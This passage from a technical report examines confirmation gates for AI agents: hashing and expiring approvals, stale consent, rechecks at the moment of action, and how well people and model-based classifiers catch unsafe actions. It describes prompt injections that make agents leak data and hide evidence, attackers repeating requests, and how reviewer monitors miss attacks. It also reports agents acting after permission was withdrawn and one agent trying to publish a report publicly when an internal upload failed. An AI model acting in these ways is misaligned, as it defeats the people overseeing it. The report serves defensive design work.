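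A confirmation that allows several uses needs the same atomic counting as one that allows a single use. Xu and colleagues gave each permitted use its own entry in the record and found no excess use with limits of one, two, five and ten. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, that agent's uses count toward the same limit. Otherwise, two agents could each send five emails under a confirmation that allows only five.

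A grant should not override the company's limits. *Agenra* checks consent and the sending quota separately, so a permitted email still counts towards the quota. In ASU's standard settings, a user's agents can take five actions, or spend 200 dollars, within ten minutes. Beyond either limit, the gateway requires a new confirmation, even if a grant covers the action.

In the simulated emails to a new recipient mentioned in the previous section, grants helped one type of reviewer and hurt another:

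| Simulated reviewer | Attack success without grants | Attack success with grants |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the main fields but sometimes misses a change | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Approves without reading 30 per cent of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With a grant, software compares the recipient and doesn't overlook a change, but a careless yes also covers later emails.

Each figure comes from only 20 trials with assumed error rates, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. The study didn't show that grants save reviewers work, because none of the benchmark's tasks involved repeating a similar action. A company should probably offer grants only for low-risk messages and put the option on a separate screen, so that a quick click on "approve" can't create a grant.

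### Choosing a lifetime

No published study appears to have tested how long a confirmation should last. Kodathala and colleagues used expiry times but didn't compare different ones. In *RetryBench*, the 24-hour limit on keys is a stated assumption, and the simulator has no clock. Any recommendation therefore rests on reasoning and on what existing products do.

Those products put time limits on different things. Ripple's *Configurable Approval Timeouts*, an announcement for users of the payment company's approval software, covers how long a request waits for an answer. The limit used to be 60 minutes for everything, but customers reported that different operations needed different times, and they can now set a limit from 5 minutes to 24 hours. OpenClaw's *Approvals*, part of the documentation for one of the audited runtimes, describes a list of pending requests that shows the time left for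 each. When a user chooses "allow always" for a scheduled automation, the permission lasts until someone revokes it, unless the user or the configuration sets it to expire after a number of days.

| Source | What the limit applies to | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *Names Are Not Objects* | A signed request from an agent | 30 seconds by default |
| UT Austin | An approval, in a teaching example | 15 minutes |
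| Ripple | A request waiting for an answer | Formerly 60 minutes, now 5 minutes to 24 hours |
| OpenClaw | A standing grant for an automation | No end date by default |

OpenClaw limits such a grant in other ways. The grant covers one exact command, and editing or deleting the automation voids it. The user can see how often the agent has used it, and revoking it takes effect at the next run. Even so, a grant without an end date will probably outlive the reason for it, because nothing prompts anyone to review it. For messages that leave the company, a default expiry of 30 days would at least make someone reconsider the grant.

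How long a request waits for review and how long a confirmation stays valid should be separate settings. A reviewer may be in a meeting for two hours, so a request that expires after ten minutes would only make the agent ask again. Once the reviewer approves, the gate can usually send within seconds, so the confirmation needs to last only long enough for a brief network fault to clear or for the agent to come back and collect the result. The example in the previous section used one expiry time for both periods, starting when the gate copied the email, so a slow reader would have used up most of it.

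A company can set the second period from its own logs. If 99 per cent of confirmed emails go out within 40 seconds, a lifetime of two minutes will rarely require a second confirmation. A very short lifetime also carries a risk, because people who have to confirm the same email twice may stop reading it.

Scheduled messages need a different rule. If the manager approves a report on Friday afternoon for Monday at 08:00, a confirmation that lasts ten minutes would expire too early, and one that lasts three days would let the agent send the report on Saturday. The confirmation should instead specify a sending window, for example from 08:00 to 08:15 on Monday. The manager can cancel until the window opens. If the gate is offline for the whole window, the report needs a new confirmation.

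A confirmation should expire sooner when the data is more sensitive, since an unused confirmation for a customer list is more useful to an attacker than one for a lunch invitation. It should also expire sooner when the underlying facts change quickly. Last quarter's totals will probably be the same tomorrow, while a price offer or a list of people with access to a folder may be out of date within minutes. Expiry limits how long the facts have to change but doesn't detect changes, so the gate also has to recheck important facts just before sending.

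## Why can exactly the approved message still have a different effect?

Suppose the agent addresses the totals-only email to `audit-team@example.com`, a group of three people at the auditor's firm. The finance manager confirms it at 10:00. At 10:03 an administrator at the firm adds a freelance consultant to the group, and at 10:04 the gate sends the email. The hash matches, and the confirmation has not expired or been used, but the email also reaches the consultant, whom the manager never considered.

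*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this failure stale consent. The approved call now has a different effect from the one the user had in view. It can happen whenever a call contains a name or leaves out a setting that other software looks up only when it acts:

| The manager approves | What changes afterwards | What the same call now does |
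|---|---|---|
| An email to a mailing list | An administrator adds an outside member | Sends the message to that person too |
| An email with a link to a shared document | A colleague pastes bank details into the document | Gives the recipient access to the bank details |
| "Attach the latest report" | Someone saves a newer file in the folder | Attaches a different report |
| Sharing a folder, with no access setting in the call | An administrator changes the default from "company" to "anyone with the link" | Makes the folder public |
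| An email to "all customers with overdue invoices" | More invoices fall due | Writes to more customers |

In every row, the arguments and their hash stay the same. A gate can avoid the problem with the latest report by copying attachments into the payload before the preview. It has less control over the mailing list and the sharing default, because other systems store them.

A software update can also change the effect of an approved call, for example if the new version of the mail tool copies every message to an outside archive. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore proposes checking each call at run time against a description of what the current version of the tool does.

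### How approval methods compare

The workshop paper tested tool calls that language models had proposed in four controlled domains, with four programming interface designs. Of the 1,377 valid proposals, 7.8 per cent (about 107) had an unsafe effect broader than the approved one when the approval named only the tool, the session or the arguments. Naming the arguments doesn't prevent this, because they stay the same when the effect changes.

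EffectGuard, the paper's own software, let none of these broadened effects through. The paper also compared two simpler methods:

- **Locking a snapshot** means refusing to act if the recorded state has changed since the approval. It stopped every unsafe effect but also blocked harmless cases in which the effect had not grown. EffectGuard blocked none of those.
- **Approving resolved arguments** means replacing names with what they stand for before asking the user. It worked well where it applied, but it applied to only 49.0 per cent of cases. It still let unsafe effects through when a reference could later point to something else or when a default setting mattered.

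Interfaces that accept a name and look it up later also gave many more opportunities for stale consent than those that work with concrete values. A company that writes its own tools can therefore avoid part of the problem by having them accept a file's fixed identifier instead of a name such as "latest report".

The 7.8 per cent figure comes from test domains built to study this fault. Nobody has measured how often a mailing list or a default changes between approval and sending in an ordinary office, where the gap may be only a few seconds.

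### The repair, step by step

EffectGuard tries the action without carrying it out, asks the user to approve the resolved effect, and checks the effect again immediately before acting. For an invoice email that also links to a note on accounting methods, a gate could do this as follows:

1. Resolve names. The gate asks the directory who belongs to `audit-team`, including the members of any groups inside it.
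2. Pin versions. It records the version of the linked note and writes every default setting into the call.
3. Dry-run. It works out who would get the email, what they could open and which extra copies the mail system would make, but sends nothing.
4. Show the resolved effect. The preview lists three people by name instead of one group address.
5. Recheck. Just before sending, the gate repeats the lookups.
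6. Compare. It sends the email if the effect is the same or smaller. If the effect has grown, it sends nothing and asks the manager about the difference.

With the new group member, the comparison would look like this:

```
                      approved at 10:00    found at 10:04
audit-team            3 people             4 people, 1 NEW
linked note           version 12           version 12
access to the note    3 named people       3 named people

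result:               HELD, nothing sent
```

The rule in the last step differs from a snapshot lock:

```
snapshot lock:   send if  state now = state at approval
effect check:    send if  effect now is contained in approved effect
```

If one of the three auditors leaves the group, the lock stops the email, while the effect check lets it go to the remaining two and saves the manager a needless question. The procedure in UT Austin's slides is closer to the lock, because it checks that nothing has changed before executing an approved proposal.

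Sending less than was approved can still do harm, however. A contract notice may have to reach every party, and a report without its page of warnings could mislead the reader. A sensible gate would apply the containment rule to recipients and access rights but require the text and attachments to match exactly.

### Why a file change can be undone and an email can't

A dry run is most reliable when the software can perform the action and then undo it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents. Its example is `make clean && make`, a common command for deleting a program's build files and rebuilding the program. What the command deletes depends on a file in the project. In one of the paper's two example projects it deletes only the build files, and in the other it also deletes the source code and its history.

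The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, then runs the command in the sandbox and records what happens. A separate language model reads a short report of changed files, secrets read and attempted connections. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a harmful tool, each paired with a harmless twin. Without approval, 71.6 per cent of the harmful tasks ended in damage, compared with 7.8 per cent under Caper. The largest benefit was in false alarms:

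| What the approving model received | Harmful tasks that ended in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented at least as much damage as observing them, but the model still treated the harmless commands as suspicious until it had a record of what they did. One observed run is still limited evidence, because a tool can behave differently at another time or when it detects a sandbox.

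Caper can reverse a command only if nothing has left the sandbox, so it switches off the network during the trial and records attempted connections. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which lets a command run and then gives the agent a summary of the changes so it can undo them. On a broader benchmark, 21.2 per cent of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7 per cent with no approval. The researchers say this is because nobody can recall a credential once it has been sent.

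*Atomix* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions. The system holds local file changes until the whole transaction succeeds, but calls to outside services take effect immediately. If the transaction fails, the system can only run a clean-up action for those calls. For an email, that would be a second email asking the recipient to delete the first. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists disclosures to outsiders among the effects that no clean-up action can undo.

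The gate can only stage an email, which means preparing the complete message, doing all the lookups and keeping the result in an outbox until the last check. Its dry run calculates what would happen, but it can't reveal everything. For example, the auditor's mailbox may forward all its mail to another address, and the company's gate can't detect this.

Some mail services can do part of the staging. Resend, a service for sending email from software, lets a program schedule a message and cancel it before it goes out. In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) cancelled a scheduled email and sent a replacement ten times, and only the replacement arrived each time. A gate could use such a service to withdraw an email if a late check finds a new group member.

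Databases can also stage changes, which helps when a change inside the company causes a message to go out. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The application approved only that change, but a database trigger (a rule that runs automatically after certain changes) also adds a notification. If another program emails such notifications to customers, the approved change causes an email that nobody reviewed.

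The researchers' software, EffectMatch, makes the change in an open transaction, lists everything the change wrote, and compares that list with what the application approved. It reverses the change if the two differ in any way, which is stricter than EffectGuard's containment rule. In tests on 206 business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct run and stopped every incorrect change the researchers introduced. When an action goes to an outside service that can't hold a transaction open, EffectMatch can only report a mismatch afterwards and stop the next steps.

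### Check first, act later

In a time-of-check to time-of-use (or check-then-use) fault, a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old answer. Stale consent is a fault of this kind in which the check is a person's decision.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such faults in the steps an agent takes without any human approval. From the 97 tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark they kept 66 that need at least two tool calls, and called the result TOCTOU-Bench. By their own reading, 56 of the 66 tasks could go wrong if something changed between two calls. They tried three defences with the model GPT-4o:

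- Rewording the user's request to discourage risky sequences cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls found 25 per cent of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 per cent in the agent's own plans.
- Joining the check and the action into a single tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the benchmark's chat tasks.

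With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. That is a difference of about three tasks out of 66, too few to say much about the combination. The evidence for a shorter gap is clearer, because the gap again fell sharply in the combined test, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

A gate can't join a manager's decision to the sending in this way, because the manager needs minutes to read the preview. It can run another check after the decision and join that check to the sending, which leaves a gap of milliseconds between the two.

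Commercial products have had faults of this kind. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, for faults that have all since been fixed. In five, an approval still applied after a relevant change. For example, a user had approved a script whose contents later changed, or a folder reached through a link that later pointed elsewhere. In the other 12, nothing changed between approval and action, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the display had left out.

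The advisories show that both faults occur in widely used software, but not how common they are, because the collection includes only published cases that met the study's criteria. The split is still useful as a warning, because a company that only adds a recheck of outside facts will miss approvals that never matched the action.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes another flaw in Claude Code, which let versions before 1.0.111 run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Only two of the 39 papers it surveys were mainly about check-then-use faults. Rashidi argues that researchers working on the MCP tool standard study the same problem under other names and rarely cite this work.

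### Rechecking at the moment of action

Four systems from 2026 repeat their checks when the agent acts. They differ mainly in what they compare.

**Commit-time authorization**, Santos-Grueiro's design, requires one complete and current justification at the moment an effect becomes permanent. The justification includes a live approval, the facts that approval relied on, and an exact match with the request. In the paper's example, someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a second approval, given for version 8, is later withdrawn. A program that checked each part separately would find a live approval (the first) and an approval for the current version (the second), although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's software rejects this combination because both facts must come from the same approval.

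In 23 runs with the agent framework LangChain, the software refused 28 changes that unmodified LangChain made without valid approval. Operations took about 50 milliseconds, on average less than a millisecond longer than with a simpler check.

Another of the paper's tests suggests why companies may overlook the fault. Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before agents changed customer records in a standard benchmark. In all 12 runs with the four stronger models, the agent made the change anyway and received full marks, because the benchmark's scorer checks only the final database.

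*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses a company's policy as rules in the proof language Lean. Before every call, its software takes a fresh snapshot of the company's records and uses it to check the rules, such as that an order must belong to the customer who wants to change it. If the software can't read a fact it needs, it blocks the call. The snapshot has a revision number for the data relevant to the decision. A user's confirmation is valid once, for one exact proposal at one revision, so it becomes void if that data changes.

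The researchers tested five Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Without protection, the agents made at least 33 changes that the rules forbid. With LEANGUARD they made none, and the share of tasks completed fell only from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent when the software explained its refusals. On a separate benchmark of attacks, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. The completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, mainly because the researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything. LEANGUARD can enforce only the rules that someone has written down, and a language model acting as judge still found breaches of the full policy in 6.5 per cent of the customer-service runs.

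**AID-Guard**, by Tong and colleagues, starts with an example similar to the invoice email. A user approves one reimbursement email with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment, and something then alters it or the records behind it. AID-Guard sends exactly the stored request. If the approval depends on data that can change, the receiving service must also confirm that the data is still at the approved version.

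In a test where the attacker fully controlled the agent, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate actions. But on 48 ordinary tasks, one model completed 41 without AID-Guard and 20 with it, while another completed 42 without it and 25 with it. Most of the additional failures occurred because the agent used slightly different arguments from those approved in advance. A gate that asks for approval after the agent has written the email should avoid many of these failures. AID-Guard also increased the median time per action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds, though it had not been optimised.

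*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a way to bind an approval to what the receiving software will do with the content. For a code change, the software works out which files the change would alter and how, starting from one particular version of the project. It saves this result in a single record with the acting account, the default settings and a one-time number. The same change applied to another version of the project produces a different record, so the software refuses it. The software also checks whether untrusted text chose a protected value such as the recipient.

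In 720 runs on AgentDojo and 400 coding runs, no unauthorised action got past these checks. The agents safely completed 231 of the 400 coding tasks. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the software couldn't read the model's output, 61 because the effect wasn't authorised, and 35 because the authorised change didn't solve the task. The checks don't test whether an authorised effect is a good idea.

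These results mostly show that the software enforces its own rules. All four systems trust the component that reports the current facts, so if a directory returns an outdated list of group members, the recheck will pass and the email will go to the wrong people.

### Payload or effect?

Kodathala and colleagues recommend hashing every argument and then running the stored call. The EffectGuard paper argues that the call is the wrong thing to bind. The disagreement is partly about wording, because Kodathala and colleagues also say their method binds the effect. But they build their record of the effect from the tool call, so the record would stay the same if a group's membership later changed.

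An approval is easier to bind to the payload than to its effect, because the gate holds the whole payload and can compare it with certainty without anyone else's cooperation. Binding the payload also stops a swapped attachment or an added blind copy. The effect is closer to what the manager cares about, but the gate has to get part of it from other systems, which may be wrong, be unavailable or refuse the request.

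How much the choice matters depends on the message. For an email to a named person with an attached file, the payload and the effect are almost the same. They differ most for groups, links and shared folders, where the gate needs help from the receiving service:

| To bind this | The service must offer | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The text and attached files | Nothing special | – |
| The members of a group | A current list, including groups inside the group | Write to named people, or warn that the members are unknown |
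| A linked document | Version numbers and links to a fixed version | Attach a copy |
| Access to a folder | An explicit access setting for each share | Don't let the agent share folders |
| Facts that may change at the last moment | A conditional request | Recheck as late as possible and accept a small gap |

A conditional request is an instruction to act only if something is still true, such as "share this folder if its access list is still version 12". The service checks and acts in one step, so nothing can change in between. Many web services support these requests. Ordinary email has no equivalent, so the sender can't ask the auditor's mail server to deliver a message only if the group still has three members.

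The best approach for outgoing mail is to put as much as possible of what determines a message's effect into the payload. Before it computes the hash, the gate can replace the company's own groups with their members' addresses, attach copies instead of links and write out every setting. The hash then covers nearly everything that could have changed. The drawbacks are that recipients may see one another's addresses and that attached copies won't include later corrections. The gate usually can't expand a group that belongs to another company, so the manager should either choose named recipients or knowingly accept whoever is in the group.

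Links need particular care because the linked content can change after the email is sent. If the email goes out on Monday and the auditor opens the linked note on Friday, they see Friday's version, which no check before sending could have covered. For confidential material, the gate should therefore send a copy or a link to a fixed version. If the auditor needs the live document, the gate has to treat every later edit as a separate outbound action.

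## How well do people and models decide when they are shown a preview?

The hash, the expiry time and the recheck protect the finance manager's decision, but they can't ensure that it's a good one. If the manager sees a preview listing 1,840 bank accounts and approves it, the gate sends all 1,840. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people and language models get such decisions right.

### Four screens for the same request

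Hossain and colleagues, whose monitor traces files back to their sources, also tested how people judge what such a monitor finds. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities. Each made 12 decisions, 960 in total, about actions an agent proposed in email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had stated, such as "summary totals only".

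Each volunteer saw one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

- **Short description:** a brief account of the action, as in an ordinary approval prompt.
- **Exact arguments:** the description plus the arguments of the tool call.
- **Full log:** the arguments, the user's original restriction and every earlier step in order of time.
- **Assembled consequence:** the same facts as the full log, arranged around one statement of what the action would do, with links to the steps that support it.

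The last screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, never showed whether an action broke the restriction, so the volunteers still had to judge that themselves.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
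| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Assembled consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when reviewers saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the screen used the same facts to state the consequence. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the second drop was 7.9 points. Its 95 per cent interval runs from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, so stating the consequence may have had no effect.

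Volunteers who saw the assembled screen approved 37 fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the short description, but only seven fewer legitimate ones, so a general tendency to refuse explains little of the drop in unsafe approvals. The larger drawback was that decisions took about twice as long with either of the two fuller screens, and volunteers rated the work as much more demanding.

Even with the best screen, people approved about one unsafe request in four, although the screen showed them both the restriction and the consequence. The assembled screen did no better than the log when a violation depended on data passing through several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each.

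Reviewing the 247 daily alerts in the earlier scanner example would take one person more than two hours at 33 seconds each. At the assembled screen's error rates, that person would release about 12 of the 48 sensitive messages and refuse about 28 of the 199 harmless ones.

Real reviewers may do worse than the volunteers, who had a reason to keep looking because half of their requests contained a violation, while in the scanner example only one alert in five is real. But a finance manager knows the ledger and the auditor, and the volunteers lacked that kind of knowledge. The researchers call their analysis exploratory because they did not register it in advance.

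### Faster checks and false confidence

A clearer display can make people more certain without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) with 12 employees of a large technology company. Each participant checked eight answers from a web-browsing agent, half of them wrong. They checked four using the agent's ordinary record of its steps and four using a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

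Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent. Judging by the published averages, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so accuracy rose only because they rejected fewer correct answers. Their average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. All these figures are rough because there were only 12 participants, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

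The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong. The researchers suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence. A trusted preview avoids this fault because the gate builds it from the payload. But a gate that adds a green "no bank accounts found" message could give similar false confidence to someone who should be looking for confidential plans.

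People may also check the agent's report instead of the result. In an earlier study by the same team, an agent's log listed three items as added to an online food order. The participant read the log and believed it, but the order contained only two.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw agents' work. They tested the work and looked through the results, but their checks did not produce the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. A gate therefore can't use the time someone spent on the page or the number of details they opened to establish that their review was careful.

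People check even less in ordinary work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. The preview of an outgoing message should put the decisive fact, such as an unexpected sheet, where someone doing a spot check will see it.

### Noticing a compromised agent

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study knew that their job was to approve or refuse. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people who were simply trying to finish a task with an agent, such as choosing a candidate or answering email. The researchers manipulated the agents, and in the email task a malicious message made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence.

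Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing:

| Warning | Participants who noticed a problem |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work after suspicious output | 25.0% |

The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the paper describes the groups as roughly equal in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 people in another. The overall result is still poor, since three-quarters of the people interrupted by an alert did not report a problem.

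When alerts interrupted participants, the share who noticed the problem rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a web search task, but only from 9.3 to 15 per cent in the email task. The researchers attribute the difference to the problem being harder to check in the email task. A preview that names the unexpected recipient should make checking easier, although the study did not test one.

Technical experience didn't help, as IT professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants. People who missed an attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some took these warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. A confirmation gate could give the same impression, and a manager who believes the gate has already caught anything dangerous has less reason to read the preview.

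### What repetition does to attention

Computer users learned to dismiss security prompts long before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate, and 2012 research showing that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested during installation. A large 2013 study of browser warnings was somewhat encouraging, because it found that the warnings' effectiveness depended strongly on their design.

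Anthropic measured the same problem with its coding agent, Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits prompt fatigue, in which people who approve one harmless request after another gradually stop reading. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation for the low refusal rates, because 17 per cent is already very low. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so some may not have cared what the commands did.

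The 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence of carelessness, because if one prompt in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent. It is more telling that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. People seem to engage more with a plan for a whole task than with single commands, though a plan also gives them more reasons to object that are unrelated to safety.

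The testers did far worse than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who refused 57 per cent of unsafe requests when they saw the exact arguments. The tasks and the people differed, so nobody can isolate the cause. One likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were bad, while the testers saw only one bad prompt in a whole session. Office work is much closer to the testers' situation.

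### Asking less often

Kodathala and colleagues simulated the trade-off between asking too often and asking too rarely. In their model, an agent works through ten tasks in a session, and each prompt makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one carelessly. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| What the gate asks about | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.35 |
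| Nothing | 0.62 |
| Only amounts and new payees | 0.31 |

Of the 0.31 in the last row, 0.25 came from actions that the gate allowed without asking and about 0.06 from attacks that the reviewer approved by mistake. Asking less often made the simulated reviewer much more reliable, but most of that benefit disappeared because the gate no longer asked about some harmful actions.

How quickly reviewers tire is an assumption in the simulation, and the ranking of the policies changes with it, so a company can't use the results to choose a policy. The simulation does show why the choice of trigger matters as much as the number of prompts.

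### Requests that keep coming back

An agent under an attacker's control can ask again after a refusal. If a reviewer misses a bad request with probability *p*, and each mistake is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* requests gets through is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 0.2,  n = 1      20%
p = 0.2,  n = 3      49%
p = 0.2,  n = 20     99%
```

A real reviewer might grow suspicious after the second request, or might give in to make the prompts stop.

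Kodathala and colleagues' gateway limits these attempts. It allows one pending request per session and three per user, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. In their simulations, repeated requests always succeeded without the limits and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. The simulated reviewer read the main fields but overlooked changes at rates the researchers assumed. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the confidence interval for the standard settings runs from 39% to 78%.

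Commonly used software has weaker protection. The researchers audited agent runtimes and were able to test seven products for a limit on the number of pending requests. None had one, and in five of them a single turn by the model produced 20 requests at once.

Limits still leave the attacker several chances, so the gate should also make each new attempt easier to recognise. The top of the preview could show that the manager has already refused two similar emails and what has changed since. After a lockout, the manager, not the agent, should decide whether to reopen the task.

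### Language models as reviewers

A language model doesn't tire after fifty prompts, and some products already use one in place of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. Each model judged every request in three forms: the agent's description, the trusted preview with the agent's text in a marked box, and the preview without that text. With repeats, the models made 6,120 decisions.

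| | Agent's description | Trusted preview |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Range across models | 0.13 to 0.52 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Harmless requests refused, all models | 0 | 0.16 |
| Range across models | 0 | 0 to 0.39 |

Every model did better with the preview than with the agent's description. The description contained no trace of an added recipient, a false account of the action or text hidden behind padding, so no model caught these attacks from it. The models caught all of them from the preview. They did almost equally well with either display on web addresses that imitated familiar ones, because the description repeated the suspicious address. Attacks that replaced a value with another plausible one were the hardest to catch from the preview, but the models still refused 88 per cent of them.

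The models refused 16 per cent of harmless requests partly because the researchers, to avoid real content, had filled many messages with stand-in text such as "report placeholder", which appeared in the preview but not in the agent's description. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2 per cent. The placeholders inflated the models' success against attacks much less. Even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would have caught 92 per cent of attacks.

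Removing the agent's explanation from the preview changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The models evidently relied on the facts when they had them, unlike the simulated approver in the earlier test, which believed whatever the agent wrote.

These results are better than those of any human study described here, but the conditions were easier. The prompt stated the user's task plainly, for example to email a named file to a named person with a given subject. The finance manager's instruction to "reconcile the invoices" leaves much more room for interpretation. A real attacker can also write the outgoing text to influence the model that reviews it, and can test versions on a widely available model until one works. The study didn't test people on the same requests, so it can't show which reviewer is better.

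### Claude Code's automatic approval

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. Two months later it announced an extension to most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's engineers explain that it lets routine actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without review. A language model, called the classifier, reviews the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so the agent's explanations can't influence its decisions and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it directly.

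The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check leans towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning examines whatever the first flags. In the engineers' earlier tests, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the slower check reduced that to 0.4 per cent, but the share of leaks missed in 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out rose from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system involves the user.

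The newer figures come from several tests:

- In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6 per cent for the testers.
- On artificial attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic had improved it.
- Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

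The figures for real sessions are the weakest evidence of the three. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the reviewer.

In a further test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This provides little evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The test was more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent of the time with Codex's own automatic reviewer.

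Anthropic ran or commissioned all these tests. Outside work shows where such reviewers struggle. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions. Wu and colleagues compared six existing safeguards, including auto mode, on commands that ran a tool with hidden harmful code. With every safeguard, at least 35.3 per cent of the harmful tasks ended in damage. This suggests that a reviewer needs to see what an action will do, whichever model makes the decision. The study did not test Anthropic's product directly, because the researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model.

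Auto mode now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. The agent had improvised the same kind of workaround that put developers' screenshots on GitHub.

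### Should a gate ask a person at all?

The case against asking people to confirm actions rests on their error rates. They approved a quarter of unsafe requests under favourable conditions and most of them under realistic ones. Each decision also takes time, and having a reviewer can make everyone else less careful. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that a record of an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability". A confirmation request that nobody read can create the same illusion. Hossain and colleagues' monitor prevented most unsafe actions without asking anyone.

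The main argument for asking a person is that some decisions depend on facts only a person has. A model can compare the workbook with the words "summary totals only", but it can't know that the manager agreed by phone this morning to send the line items. As noted earlier, Anthropic's classifier tends to make mistakes on this kind of question.

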